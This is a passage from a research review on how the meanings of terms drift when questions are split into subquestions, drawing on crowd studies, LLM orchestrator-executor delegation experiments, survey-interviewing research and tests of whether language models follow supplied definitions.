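One of their errors is very close to drift. Two relevant reports referred to terrorists by aliases, and a different report revealed whose aliases they were. Workers who saw one report at a time couldn't know this, and the crowd left both reports out. Whoever set the puzzle counted anything done under an alias as information about the terrorists, but a worker with a list of four names took that to mean reports containing those names. Three people rated each report and the majority decided, which is the kind of voting Ought had suggested, but it failed because all three lacked the same fact.

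Better wording at the first stage wouldn't have solved the problem either, because nobody handing out the reports to be rated could have listed the aliases without first reading the report that revealed them. The council, by contrast, already knew what it meant by "child" and only had to pass it on. Later workers made the loss worse by neither extracting the facts about aliases nor recognising them as relevant.

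Li and colleagues classified these cases as insufficient context and had a separate category for misinterpretation. In one misinterpretation, a worker listed "Sudan and Afghanistan" as a single possible target, when the report mentioned them as places where a terrorist had trained. This might be drift, if the worker took "location" to mean any place in the text. But the category also includes someone who got the order of two dates wrong, so its size wouldn't be a drift rate.

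Bad handoffs caused only some of the problems. When the researchers gave some of the workers extracting facts a perfect selection of reports, those workers found fewer of the important facts than those who received the crowd's flawed selection. Shared information didn't always help either. One report mentioned a terrorist by the same name that was on everybody's list, but most of the workers who rated it called it irrelevant.

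## How often do terms drift when language models do the decomposing?

No published study appears to have measured how often a term drifts when a language model splits a question and other models answer the parts. The closest count is from Kwon, DG and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, who traced 20 of the 150 errors they examined to subquestions that had moved away from a correct definition. Studies of AI agents that delegate to each other mostly count other faults, namely instructions that never arrived and duplicated work.

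### What a direct measurement would need

Researchers would have to write down what a term means in the parent question before anyone splits that question. If they work this out afterwards, they will be guessing when they have already seen the wrong answer. The council example makes this easy because its parent question defines "child".

They would also have to find out how the worker read the term, which they can't tell from a bare answer of 1,000. They could ask the worker, but a model may make up a definition afterwards that it never applied. A better check is to send the subquestion to fresh copies of the model, each with a different definition attached, and see which definition reproduces the original answer. This is much easier with models than with people, who remember their first attempt.

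In the notation used earlier, a worker's reading of a term is sᵢ(t) and the intended meaning is r(t). The simplest drift rate would be:

(pairs of a subquestion and a term where sᵢ(t) ≠ r(t)) ÷ (all such pairs checked)

A second rate could count only the mismatches that changed a worker's answer. Both rates can be high even when the final answers look correct. In the primes example, some misreadings of "between" still gave a total of four.

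The sample has to include questions that were answered correctly, because looking only at failures can mislead. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which several models discussed the same question without decomposing it. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35 per cent of each, but someone who looked only at the failures might have thought these errors were a major cause. By contrast, groups stuck with a wrong framing of the question in 60 per cent of failed debates and 8 per cent of successful ones. To label the successful debates fairly, the researchers left the outcome out of the labelling prompt. A study of drift should do the same, because anyone who knows that an answer is wrong will more easily see ambiguity in the question.

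### A correct definition and the wrong questions

The SAGE benchmark tests whether a model can match a word in context to one of ten pictures. For "lift" in "lift surgery", the right picture shows an operating room.

One method Kwon and colleagues tried works like a small question tree. A language model reads the phrase and some dictionary entries, then writes a one-sentence definition. The method expands the definition with details that a picture could show, sorts these details into object, attribute, and state or event, and turns each into a yes/no question. Gemma3-12B, a model that accepts images, answers the questions about every picture. The method then picks the picture with the highest average probability of "yes".

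The definition correctly described "lift surgery" as plastic surgery to remove wrinkles and other signs of ageing from the face. But all three questions were about physically lifting things, and one mentioned a box and a crane. A picture of a helicopter lifting vehicles scored 0.990, and the picture of the operating room scored 0.001.

Sometimes a single question was enough to make the wrong picture win. The definition of "milk river" correctly identified a 729-mile tributary of the Missouri. On the first question, about whether the picture showed a liquid, the river and a bottle of milk scored almost the same. On the next, about a "white or creamy substance", the bottle scored 0.731 and the river scored zero, so the bottle won.

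Kwon and colleagues examined 50 errors by hand from each of three question sets, which focused on nouns, verbs and named entities. They put each error in one category.

| Cause of the error | Nouns | Verbs | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The definition had the wrong meaning | 26% | 12% | 10% |
| The questions drifted from the definition | 20% | 18% | 2% |
| The questions favoured different pictures | 6% | 6% | 6% |
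| The questions fitted several pictures | 32% | 48% | 76% |
| The model misjudged a picture | 16% | 16% | 6% |

The second row amounts to ten, nine and one errors. These are shares of errors, so they don't directly measure how many questions drifted. The method chose the right picture for 78.6, 71.7 and 56.7 per cent of the items in the three sets. If the 50 errors from each set were typical, drift was the main cause of a wrong choice on about 4, 5 and 1 per cent of all items. This rough estimate of the harm from drift leaves out any item where one question drifted but the other two still led to the right picture.

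Some of the categorisations are also debatable. One item involved a man about to fly a kite, and the method generated a question about whether the picture showed a bird or an animal. Kwon and colleagues put this under questions that favoured different pictures, because another question, about whether the object was flying, favoured the right one. It could also count as drift, or the definition could be at fault, since "to move autonomously through the air" suits a bird better than a kite.

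Errors in the first row look like drift but began before the model split the question. "Wild torch" refers to a plant, but the model defined it as a portable light. The subquestions then used that same definition and picked out a flashlight, so the term did not drift between the definition and the subquestions.

In the council example, the worker supplied the wrong meaning, but in "lift surgery" it came from whoever wrote the subquestions. The model that answered them had the correct definition in its prompt, along with the word, the phrase and the question. It still said yes to the helicopter, which was reasonable, since the question was about lifting. The instructions for expanding the definition prohibited "sense drift", and those for writing the questions prohibited reinterpreting the word. These warnings didn't prevent every error, but they may have prevented some, since Kwon and colleagues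 didn't test a version without them.

Accuracy on the benchmark is also a poor guide to drift. Drift was rarest for named entities, yet splitting lowered accuracy most there, from 64.6 per cent when pictures were ranked against the whole definition to 56.7 per cent with separate questions. Most of this loss came from questions that were faithful to the definition but too general. For example, asking whether a picture shows a grey fighter jet doesn't distinguish a Su-27 from an F-16. For verbs, splitting raised accuracy from 67.2 to 71.7 per cent, although drift caused almost a fifth of the remaining errors that the researchers examined.

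### When one model writes another's question

Many AI systems now search the web by having one model, the orchestrator, divide a request into parts and send each to an executor, which sees only what the orchestrator writes. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared this setup with a single model doing all the searching. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for simple facts such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. Each executor was a fresh copy of the orchestrator's model and returned only its final answer to the orchestrator.

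One of the books was *The Night We Met* by Abby Jimenez, which came out in 2026, after GPT-5's training data ended. GPT-5 sent its executor a subquestion about the release year of Lord Huron's song "The Night We Met" instead. The executor returned 2015, which is correct for the song but not the book.

This is very close to drift as this report defines it. The executor correctly answered the question it received, but the final answer was wrong because a name had come to refer to something else. One complication is that the user's request, as the researchers quote it, asks for the release year of "each of the following" without saying that the titles are books. GPT-5 could have inferred that from the other titles, but the executor didn't have the list, and the orchestrator's added detail made the title seem unambiguous.

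The researchers used a language model to find details that the first request to each executor had added to the user's wording, then checked whether those details were right. The table shows how often GPT-5 was right when the detail it added was the kind of work, such as a novel, film or song.

| Arrangement | Older books | 2026 books |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, searching directly | 91% | 63% |
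| Orchestrator that had to delegate | 93% | 6% |
| Orchestrator that could choose | 76% | 4% |

When GPT-5 described books to an executor, it was usually right about familiar books and almost always wrong about new ones. The other orchestrators also did worse on new books. When it had to delegate, gpt-oss-120b fell from 58 to 21 per cent.

The 6 per cent success rate covers only requests that mentioned a kind of work, and a wrong detail doesn't always produce a wrong answer, since an executor looking for a film may find the book instead. The rate therefore doesn't mean that 94 per cent of the questions drifted. But an executor can find the right work and still answer wrongly. GPT-5 asked another executor about "the most notable film or short film" called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel. The correct book appeared in the search results three times, but the executor guessed 1913 and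 the orchestrator passed that on.

Delegation made GPT-5 much less accurate on the new books. It gave the right year for 91 per cent of them when it searched directly, 60 per cent when it had to delegate and 52 per cent when it could choose between the two. On older books, all three figures were between 92 and 95 per cent. Changed meanings may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5's accuracy on economic growth in 2025 fell even further, from 89 to 35 per cent when it had to delegate, and most of that loss probably has another cause, because country names are seldom misunderstood.

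One likely cause is that the orchestrator can't see what went wrong during a search. When a website blocked access to a page, single models answered about 73 per cent of the affected items correctly, compared with 54 per cent when the orchestrator had to delegate. A single model has a record of which page failed and can try another. An orchestrator gets this information only if the executor reports it, so it may send the next executor to the same page. In that case, both models interpret the question correctly but lack the evidence to answer it.

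### Lost instructions and repeated work

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) has the clearest count of information lost at a handoff. It tests whether language models can build AI agents. An orchestrator collects requirements, such as domain rules and answers from stakeholders, and hands the coding to sub-agents. Each sub-agent starts a new conversation and sees what the orchestrator writes and any files saved in the workspace.

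When a build failed over a particular detail, the researchers checked whether the orchestrator had obtained that detail and whether any request to a sub-agent contained it. In 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9 per cent, the orchestrator had obtained the detail but never passed it on. The researchers consider this a lower bound because they attributed the failure to the sub-agent when the detail arrived after it had written the code. In one group of tasks, on reviewing compliance with rules, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Some of that gap may exist because tasks with more rules are harder to build for and also make omissions more likely.

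A study of drift could borrow this method, since it compares the information the parent had with what it sent. It would catch the council's mistake if the researchers searched for the age limit, which was missing from what the worker received. A search for the word "children" would find nothing wrong, because that word did reach the worker. Even a missing age limit only makes drift possible, since a worker who happens to use eighteen will still give the right number.

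*PerspectiveGap* (2026) tested 27 models on writing instructions for teams of agents with different roles. With one arrangement of roles, the models omitted two similar handoff instructions in 7.6 and 9.6 per cent of cases, and sent them to a role that shouldn't have had them in 23.7 and 26.6 per cent. With another arrangement, they misdirected the same two instructions much less often (0.7 and 7.6 per cent) but omitted them more often (9.8 and 17.0 per cent). If simple errors like these vary so much with the arrangement of a team, a drift rate measured in one system probably won't apply to another.

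*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which tests agents on workplace tasks, describes requests that lacked information the next agent needed. That agent either asked for clarification or stalled, which made the omission easy to notice. A worker whose term has drifted usually keeps going without asking, so the drift is harder to notice.

Repeated work is a separate issue. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiments, orchestrators immediately sent out the same task again after 6.6 per cent of executors' answers about older facts and 8.6 per cent of those about newer ones, often when the first answer was right. Occasionally an orchestrator rejected an answer outright. When one executor correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, the orchestrator decided that the year was 2022 and the "subagent is wrong". Both were referring to the same book and disagreed only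 about its publication year, so a count of communication failures that included this case would overstate drift.

### Answers that change when the meaning doesn't

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) show in *The Wording Effect* that comparing a model's answers to an original question and a reworded one, though an easy way to look for drift, would greatly overestimate it. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, two in mathematics and one in general knowledge, and had a language model reword them. Another model discarded any version whose correct answer had changed, which left about 20 versions per problem. Eight models then answered every version, with randomness turned off so that chance variation between runs would not affect the results.

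On average, for 45.9 per cent of the problems, a model got the original wording right but at least one rewording wrong. For another 28.8 per cent, it got the original wrong and at least one rewording right. Thakur and colleagues call these changes in correctness "drift", although they designed the rewordings to keep the meaning the same.

In one example, the model has to work out the total thickness of four books on a shelf, which is 188 millimetres. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the right answer to the original wording, a very polite version and a version for an artist arranging a studio. When the problem became a series of questions about the individual books and then the total, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information.

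The 45.9 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a single wrong answer among about 20 rewordings counts as a failure. The models answered about 59 per cent of the original problems correctly, and on roughly three-quarters of those they got at least one rewording wrong. An independent 7 per cent chance of error on each of 20 rewordings would be enough to produce that result.

Some of the changes may also be real changes of meaning. The possible rewordings included removing content and adding ambiguity, and only another language model checked whether the answer stayed the same. Thakur and colleagues say they did not measure how well that model agreed with people. When different models wrote, checked and marked the rewordings, the share of problems that went from right to wrong fell to between 34.0 and 36.2 per cent, which is still high.

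A study of drift can measure how often answers change with wording alone and subtract that rate. Suppose that removing a definition from a subquestion changes 12 per cent of the answers, and that removing a harmless sentence of the same length changes 7 per cent. Only the extra five percentage points would be evidence that the missing definition mattered, because the other seven would reflect ordinary sensitivity to wording rather than a change of meaning.

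### Meanings that change when the answer doesn't

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may give the same answer after the meaning of the question has changed. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models 50 programming problems, changing one important word at a time, for example "max" to "min". They then ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problem. Programs that did the new task should have failed these tests, but only 54 per cent of the programs failed. The rest still solved the original problem, which the models had probably seen in training.

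Even 54 per cent may be too high, because the models also failed around 8 to 15 per cent of the original problems, and some of the programs that failed the old tests may just have been faulty. Three of the six models were reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and they were no more sensitive to the changes than the others.

Replacing words with technical terms affected the models less than replacing them with simple opposites. One problem was to count the segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of characters other than spaces. Ismailov and Asanova replaced "characters" with "phonemes" (units of sound) and later with "morphemes" (units of meaning). All six models kept writing programs that split the text at the spaces. One of the reasoning models repeated the definition with "morphemes" in brackets after "characters", as if the two words meant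 the same thing.

Familiar names made the problem worse. When the researchers changed the key word but kept the original function name, the typical share of programs passing the old tests was 46 per cent. When they replaced the name with a meaningless one, the share fell to 34 per cent. If a subquestion resembles a well-known question, a model may therefore answer the well-known one instead, even if the parent has included a definition that distinguishes the two. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

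This makes it hard to measure drift from identical answers with and without a definition. The worker may have used the intended meaning both times, or it may have used the default reading even when given the definition. Test questions therefore need to have different answers under the two readings, and the researchers need to know both answers. The council's question would qualify, since the two readings of "children" lead to 1,300 and 1,000.

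## Do people read the same word the same way, and do definitions help them?

People often disagree about what an ordinary word covers, and a definition helps them most when someone who knows it volunteers it and explains how it applies. The best evidence comes from survey research, where one person decides what a question means and another has to answer it. This is the closest human situation to a handoff that researchers have studied in detail, though none of the experiments used a question tree. Some of them did use the kind of test question that a study of drift would need, with a known right answer that an ordinary reading can miss.

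### How far ordinary readings differ

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, studied how people's concepts of familiar things, including animals, differ. According to Medical Xpress (2023), most participants agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but they disagreed about whether he is interesting and whether seals are graceful. Three of the same researchers had argued earlier, in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019), that people are unaware that others don't always share their concepts. That would help explain why parents leave terms undefined and workers don't ask about them.

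Differences like these don't always matter. Two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful will probably count the same number of seals on a beach. Problems arise when people disagree about which things belong in a category. *Everyday Concepts and Classification Errors* gives the example of furniture, which includes a chair more clearly than a television or a lamp. People may be unsure about such borderline cases even after settling on a definition.

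*Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, a 2005 review by Conrad and Schober, describes a study in which Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad looked for such differences in questions about smoking. In a laboratory, 125 New Yorkers answered questions from a US government survey by telephone, then filled in a multiple-choice questionnaire about what they had taken the terms to mean. They then answered the survey questions again with the official definitions alongside.

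One survey question was "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" Some people counted cigars, pipes or marijuana. Others left out cigarettes they hadn't bought themselves or had only taken a puff from. These differences misclassified 10 per cent of respondents as smokers or non-smokers for the rest of the survey.

A respondent's understanding differed from the official definition in at least one way more than 59 per cent of the time. When it did, the respondent's answer was unreliable 45 per cent of the time, judging by the corrections people made once they had the definitions. These figures resemble the two drift rates described earlier, one for all mismatches and the other for mismatches that change an answer. Multiplying the two figures suggests that a mismatch and a changed answer occurred together about 27 per cent of the time.

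That probably overstates the harm, since people change some of their answers whenever they are asked the same question twice. The list of possible meanings may also have suggested distinctions that nobody made while answering by telephone. The figures are for words about smoking, so they are weak evidence of how often terms drift in a question tree.

### When the interviewer may explain

Researchers usually can't check what people say about their own lives. In *How Interviewers’ Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*, Conrad and Schober describe a laboratory experiment they published in 1997, which avoided this problem by asking people about invented situations. Each respondent had floor plans, receipts and short descriptions. A professional interviewer telephoned and asked 12 questions from government surveys, whose published definitions determined the right answers.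 The interviewers knew the definitions but couldn't see the floor plans or receipts.

One question asked how many half bathrooms a house had. The official definition requires two of three fixtures: a toilet, a sink, and a bath or shower. In the straightforward version, the floor plan showed a small room with a toilet and a sink. In the complicated version, the room had only one fixture, so it didn't count, but a respondent who hadn't heard the definition could only guess whether it did.

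All 22 interviewers spent about an hour learning the definitions. Half then trained to read each question exactly as written and never explain it. If a respondent asked for help, these interviewers could repeat the question or ask for the respondent's own interpretation. The other half also read each question as written, but could then say whatever would help the respondent understand it, even if the respondent hadn't asked.

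| Interviewers | Correct, straightforward cases | Correct, complicated cases | Median length of interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could only read the question | 97% | 28% | 3.4 minutes |
| Could also explain it | 98% | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

Every respondent heard the same question, so the wording alone can't explain the gap. Testing the questions only on typical cases would have revealed no problems. A parent who tests a subquestion on an easy example could miss a problem in the same way.

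The researchers picked situations that the definitions were needed to settle, and made half of the cases complicated, so the 28 per cent doesn't measure how often people misread survey questions. A high error rate in such cases shows only how much a missing definition can matter.

One reason survey organisations tell interviewers not to explain things is that explanations could introduce new errors. In this experiment, interviewers made mistakes in about 7 per cent of the cases where they gave explicit information, and respondents still answered more than half of those correctly. The extra time was a bigger drawback, since even the shortest interview with explanations took about as long as the longest one without. Some interviewers were new to the definitions and read out long ones in full when only part was relevant.

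### The same questions in real homes

Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, then tried the two methods on 227 people across the United States. Everyone answered the same ten questions about their own homes and purchases twice, roughly a week apart. In the first interview, no interviewer explained what the questions meant. In the second, 109 people had an interviewer who could explain and 118 had one who couldn't.

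One survey question was "How many people live in your home?" A respondent answered five, then mentioned a sister at college who lived there in the summer. This was a clear sign that the respondent might be counting the wrong people, but the interviewer wasn't allowed to clarify the question and asked only how many the respondent would say lived there. The answer stayed at five. A week later, a different interviewer explained that the survey left out people who were away at school, and the respondent changed the answer to four.

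People changed 11.0 per cent of their answers when the second interviewer only read the questions, and 21.8 per cent when the interviewer could explain. Conrad and Schober attributed the first figure to ordinary errors of memory and reporting. In their later review, they used the difference to estimate that people's circumstances were complicated about 11 per cent of the time. The method suggested above for separating drift in language models from ordinary sensitivity to wording uses the same kind of subtraction. The estimate is a rough rate for ten questions about housing and purchases, so it can't be applied to subquestions on other topics.

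To check whether changed answers were also better ones, the interviewers asked people to list the purchases behind each "yes". In the first interviews, 57 per cent of these purchases fitted the official definitions. The share was again 57 per cent when a second interviewer read out the same questions without explaining them, but it rose to 95 per cent when the second interviewer could explain them. Repeating the questions in the same words did not bring people closer to the intended meaning, which is a reason to doubt that repeating a subquestion would correct drift.

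The survey asked people to list purchases only after a "yes", so it could not check whether a "no" was mistaken. The interviewers who could explain definitions also warned people at the start that the official ones might differ from their own, and this warning may explain part of the effect. But when people with these interviewers changed a purchase answer from yes to no, only 21 per cent of the purchases they dropped had fitted the definition, compared with 52 per cent when interviewers gave no explanations. The higher figure is about what you would expect if the changes had nothing to do with the definition.

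The explanations raised the median interview from five minutes to nine. Most were unnecessary in the recordings that the researchers examined closely, where 76 per cent of interventions left the answer unchanged. More recently, West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, found in a national face-to-face survey that conversational interviewing improved answers without making them depend much more on which interviewer a person got.

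### Definitions that people have to ask for

People rarely think they need a definition, so a glossary that workers can open when they need it may be a poor substitute for all this explaining, even if it takes less effort. In the recordings from the household survey, respondents asked for clarification on only 6 of 165 questions, even though their interviewers had encouraged them to ask if they had the slightest doubt. In the laboratory, where half of the cases were deliberately awkward, people asked about fewer than half of the awkward ones (39 per cent in the conference report and 47 per cent in the 2005 review).

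People might keep quiet because asking takes effort or makes them look ignorant. Conrad and Schober tested this by moving the questions to a screen, where respondents could click for a definition without talking to anybody. Giving respondents a reason to look up definitions mattered more than making it easy. When the instructions told them to look up definitions to be sure they had understood, they did so in 83 per cent of the complicated cases. When the instructions said only that definitions were available, the figure was 23 per cent, lower than the rate at which people asked for clarification by telephone.

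People also ask for definitions more often when they need the right meaning for a purpose of their own. In another experiment, some participants answered a survey question about how many bedrooms a home had, while others had to find its rent in a table arranged by number of bedrooms. Both groups had to decide whether a den that someone slept in was a bedroom. Across complicated cases like this one, the people looking up rents asked for definitions 47.7 per cent of the time and the survey respondents 23.4 per cent. Conrad and Schober attribute the difference to survey respondents losing nothing by misunderstanding a question and assuming that its writers chose words an ordinary person would understand. A worker in a question tree is in much the same position as a survey respondent, since somebody else will use the answer.

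Seeing an irrelevant part of a definition can prompt people to look up the rest. In a study the review also describes, Lind, Schober and Conrad (2001) added a line from the definition to a question about how many people live in a house. In one version, the line settled the respondent's case, for example by excluding a child away at college. In another, it said that live-in servants count, which was irrelevant. People clicked for the full definition 42.7 per cent of the time after the irrelevant line, compared with 25.0 per cent with no added line and 21.4 per cent after the relevant one. The mention of servants apparently made them suspect that "live" had a technical meaning. A parent who can't predict which part of a definition a worker will need might include an unexpected detail from it to prompt the worker to look up the rest.

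### Definitions that arrive unasked

Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) separated two things the original experiment had combined: whether interviewers could offer help without being asked, and whether they could use their own words. The table shows how often people were right in the complicated cases.

| What the interviewer could do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only read the question | 28% |
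| Read out the definition when asked | 59% |
| Explain the definition in their own words when asked | 55% |
| Read out the definition, asked or not | 66% |
| Explain the definition in their own words, asked or not | 87% |

Giving definitions on request closed about half the gap between the worst method and the best. Letting interviewers volunteer the official text added only a little, and about a third of the answers were still wrong. The big improvement came when interviewers could choose both when and how to explain.

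One likely reason is that a definition can be hard to apply. The official definitions for the five housing questions averaged 120 words, and someone paraphrasing can pick out the part that fits the case. Even then, the definition may need clarifying. In the household survey, an interviewer explained that two areas counted as separate rooms only if a permanent partition divided them from floor to ceiling. The respondent then asked whether that made the kitchen and front room a single room. The interviewer could confirm that it did, but a worker with only a written glossary would have had to decide alone.

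Another option is to write the definition into the question. Whether this is practical depends on how people misunderstand the term. In 130 of the 139 misunderstandings Conrad and Schober found about moving expenses, people counted either the cost of transporting themselves or do-it-yourself costs such as hiring a truck. Asking about "professional moving" and excluding people's own transport might have prevented nearly all the misunderstandings. For furniture, the misunderstandings involved 23 of the 26 parts of the definition, so a question that dealt with them all would be too long to follow.

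The council's question about children in the district contains a term of each kind. The council can define "child" by adding "under eighteen" to the subquestion. "Live in the district" is harder to define, because boarding-school pupils and children who split the week between two parents raise separate problems, and somebody will eventually find a case the council didn't foresee.

If workers behave like survey respondents, a parent should attach the relevant definition to each subquestion instead of storing it in a glossary that workers may never open. The definition should be short and address the mistake a worker is most likely to make. For terms like "live in", the parent should also ask which cases the worker counted, since the lists of purchases showed misunderstandings that a "yes" had hidden.

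### People who listen but can't interrupt

Interviewers and respondents can check that they understand each other as they go. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, argue that this checking is part of asking a question. In their example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but she doesn't catch it and has to check what he said. Clark and Brennan hold that Alan hasn't managed to ask his question until he and Barbara both believe she has understood it. By that standard, a parent who sends off a subquestion and gets back only a number can't tell whether it was understood, so they don't know whether they have managed to ask it.

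Schober and Clark (1989) tested how much better people understand a conversation when they take part in it than when they only hear it. A director told a matcher how to arrange twelve abstract figures in order, and the pair repeated the task several times with the same figures. A third person heard the same instructions and tried to follow them, but could not speak. If the words alone were enough to convey the meaning, this listener should have done as well as the matcher. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) count the experiment among those that confirmed their theory that partners understand more than overhearers because people establish what they mean together.

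This affects what a parent can do with a clarification that one worker has requested. Suppose one worker asks the council about boarding pupils, and the council copies the exchange to everyone else. The other workers are overhearers. They have the answer to the first worker's problem, but a worker puzzled by shared custody gets no help from it. A reviewer who reads the exchange later is also an overhearer. The disadvantage may be smaller in writing, because a worker can reread a text. It may also be smaller for everyday words than for abstract shapes, which have no agreed names, so the director and matcher have to invent descriptions.

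### Where the comparison breaks down

The interviewers in these studies had official definitions and an hour of training in them. A parent may never have written down what a term means, or may have noticed only some of their assumptions, so they can't pass on the definition however well the handoff works.

The method that got 87 per cent of complicated cases right also depended on a two-way conversation, which a basic question tree leaves out. None of the five laboratory conditions matches a worker who always has a written definition in view. The second round of the smoking study comes closer. People corrected answers when they had definitions beside the questions, but the researchers had no independent record of how much anyone had smoked. Conrad and Schober also doubted that people filling in paper questionnaires read the definitions as often as they need to.

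The rates at which people ask for definitions are probably the least transferable result. A respondent at home may want to get off the phone, whereas Ought's judges, for example, had agreed to weigh evidence carefully. A language model processes whatever definition the parent puts in its prompt, but it may not answer according to that definition.

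## Does giving a language model the definition hold it to the intended meaning?

A language model that is given a definition usually keeps to the intended meaning, provided that the definition comes from the source and includes the details the answer depends on. A worker that never receives the definition is a bigger problem, because it is hard to tell from its answers that anything is missing.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, separately studied a model's ability to follow a definition in the prompt and its ability to recognise that one is absent. A model that sees one passage of a long document is in much the same position as a worker that sees one subquestion, though the study didn't use question trees.

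The main example comes from a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in its Exhibit A. Another clause tells the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Suppose another company starts using a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. Someone who had read only the reporting clause would probably say the distributor has to report it, since people who protect a brand normally watch for lookalikes. But under the contract's definition, the duty covers only the listed names. When asked whether the distributor had to report the similar name, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

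### Can models follow a stated meaning?

Wu and Xiao first checked whether models could follow a new meaning. They used 1,244 items that people had written for *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie and colleagues' collection of tasks on which larger models do worse. One item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, so the right answer is 4. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8 per cent of items, GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0 per cent. Guessing between the two answers would have scored about 50 per cent.

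In 2023, even the best models struggled with these items. In *Inverse Scaling*, every series of models scored above chance at its smallest size, but more than half scored at or below chance at their largest. The person who submitted the task had suspected that larger models would have more confidence in the ordinary meanings, which would make those meanings harder to override.

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. The researchers gave new values to 15 constants and asked 19 models questions of increasing difficulty. An easy question asked for the first digit of π. A hard one asked for the Earth's surface area, which a model has to calculate using π even though the question doesn't mention it.

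When the new values were wildly unrealistic, Meta's Llama 405B gave the ordinary answer to none of the easy questions and four of the 15 hard ones. When the researchers redefined one constant as another, for example π as Planck's constant, it gave the ordinary answer to eight of the hard ones. Llama 8B, a much smaller model, did so for three. Part of this difference is unsurprising, because a model can't give an ordinary answer it can't work out, and Llama 8B could solve only eight of the hard questions with the ordinary values, while Llama 405B could solve 11.

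Stringli and colleagues tested extended reasoning only on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it made little difference. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are outdated. But a worker can still make the same mistake if it applies a definition when the question names the term but not when the term comes up halfway through a calculation.

A small change of meaning may be easier to ignore than a bizarre one. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) had models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One version of the instructions said that a sentence follows if it is possibly true, rather than necessarily true, given the other sentence. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with both this version and the correct one, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

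GPT-4's average score fell from 0.83 to 0.74 when the researchers swapped the definitions among the three labels. A model that followed the swapped definitions would have scored about zero or lower against the usual labels. Mohammadi and colleagues took the drop as evidence that models generally prioritize the stated definition, but GPT-4 seems to have relied mostly on the label names.

That was useful for GPT-4 because the swapped definitions were wrong. It would be a problem for the council, whose definition of "child" differs slightly from ordinary usage. However, GPT-4 is several generations old, and definitions helped more often in specialised tasks such as classifying posts about mental health. Wu and Xiao's questions are a better guide to how current models handle realistic definitions.

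### What the source's definition adds

Wu and Xiao wrote four sets of multiple-choice questions, with four options per question. For the first set, they invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and defined every term before generating any text. The other three sets came from commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the documentation of a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange. Three models answered questions with and without definitions, though not every model answered every set.

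The table shows DeepSeek V4 Flash's results on 761 questions about the invented vocabularies. The glosses in the last two rows are short explanations of the term. A model wrote the first kind from the source. DeepSeek wrote the second kind itself, knowing the general subject but without seeing the source.

| What the model received | Correct answers | Errors fixed | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
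| No definition | 69.9% | | |
| The source's definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| A gloss drafted from the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| Its own gloss | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

The last row suggests that a parent can't prevent misunderstandings by asking each worker to define its terms before answering, because the worker can only write down its default reading and so has no more information than before. The definition may still be useful to the parent, who can compare it with the intended meaning.

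On 456 of these questions, DeepSeek got 44.2 per cent wrong when the vocabulary gave an ordinary word a new meaning, compared with 25.3 per cent for made-up words and 14.8 per cent for words used in their usual sense. Wu and Xiao found the same order for GPT-6-astra, at 36.5, 12.7 and 4.2 per cent. A parent that coins a new term may therefore get better answers than one that gives "child" a special meaning, even if neither attaches a definition.

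A definition made some questions too easy because the right option shared words with it. Picking the option that shared the most words with the drafted gloss would have answered 68.6 per cent of the 456 questions correctly. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions that their check for shared words didn't flag for any of the three texts. The source's definition raised accuracy on these from 61.7 to 91.1 per cent, while the model's own gloss lowered it to 54.4 per cent. The source's definition does help, though the 96.6 per cent figure is probably too high.

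### Why definitions helped less in contracts

When GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 questions about real contracts, adding the contract's own definition raised its accuracy only from 78.7 to 84.0 per cent. With the definition, the model corrected 163 of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

One reason is that a contract's definition often refers to other text. For example, if a contract defines "Trademarks" as the names in Exhibit A, a model also needs Exhibit A to tell whether a particular name counts. In one question that Wu and Xiao reviewed, the answer depended on a redacted exhibit.

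Some of the apparent errors may also have been correct answers. Models drafted the questions and answer keys, and nobody has checked most of the keys. When two other models checked 20 questions from each set against the sources, both supported the key for 18 of the questions about invented vocabularies but only 13 of those about contracts. One of the researchers then reviewed nine contract questions, most of them probably ones with disputed keys, and found six invalid or insufficiently supported. If a key is wrong, a model that starts applying the definition correctly can appear to make a new error.

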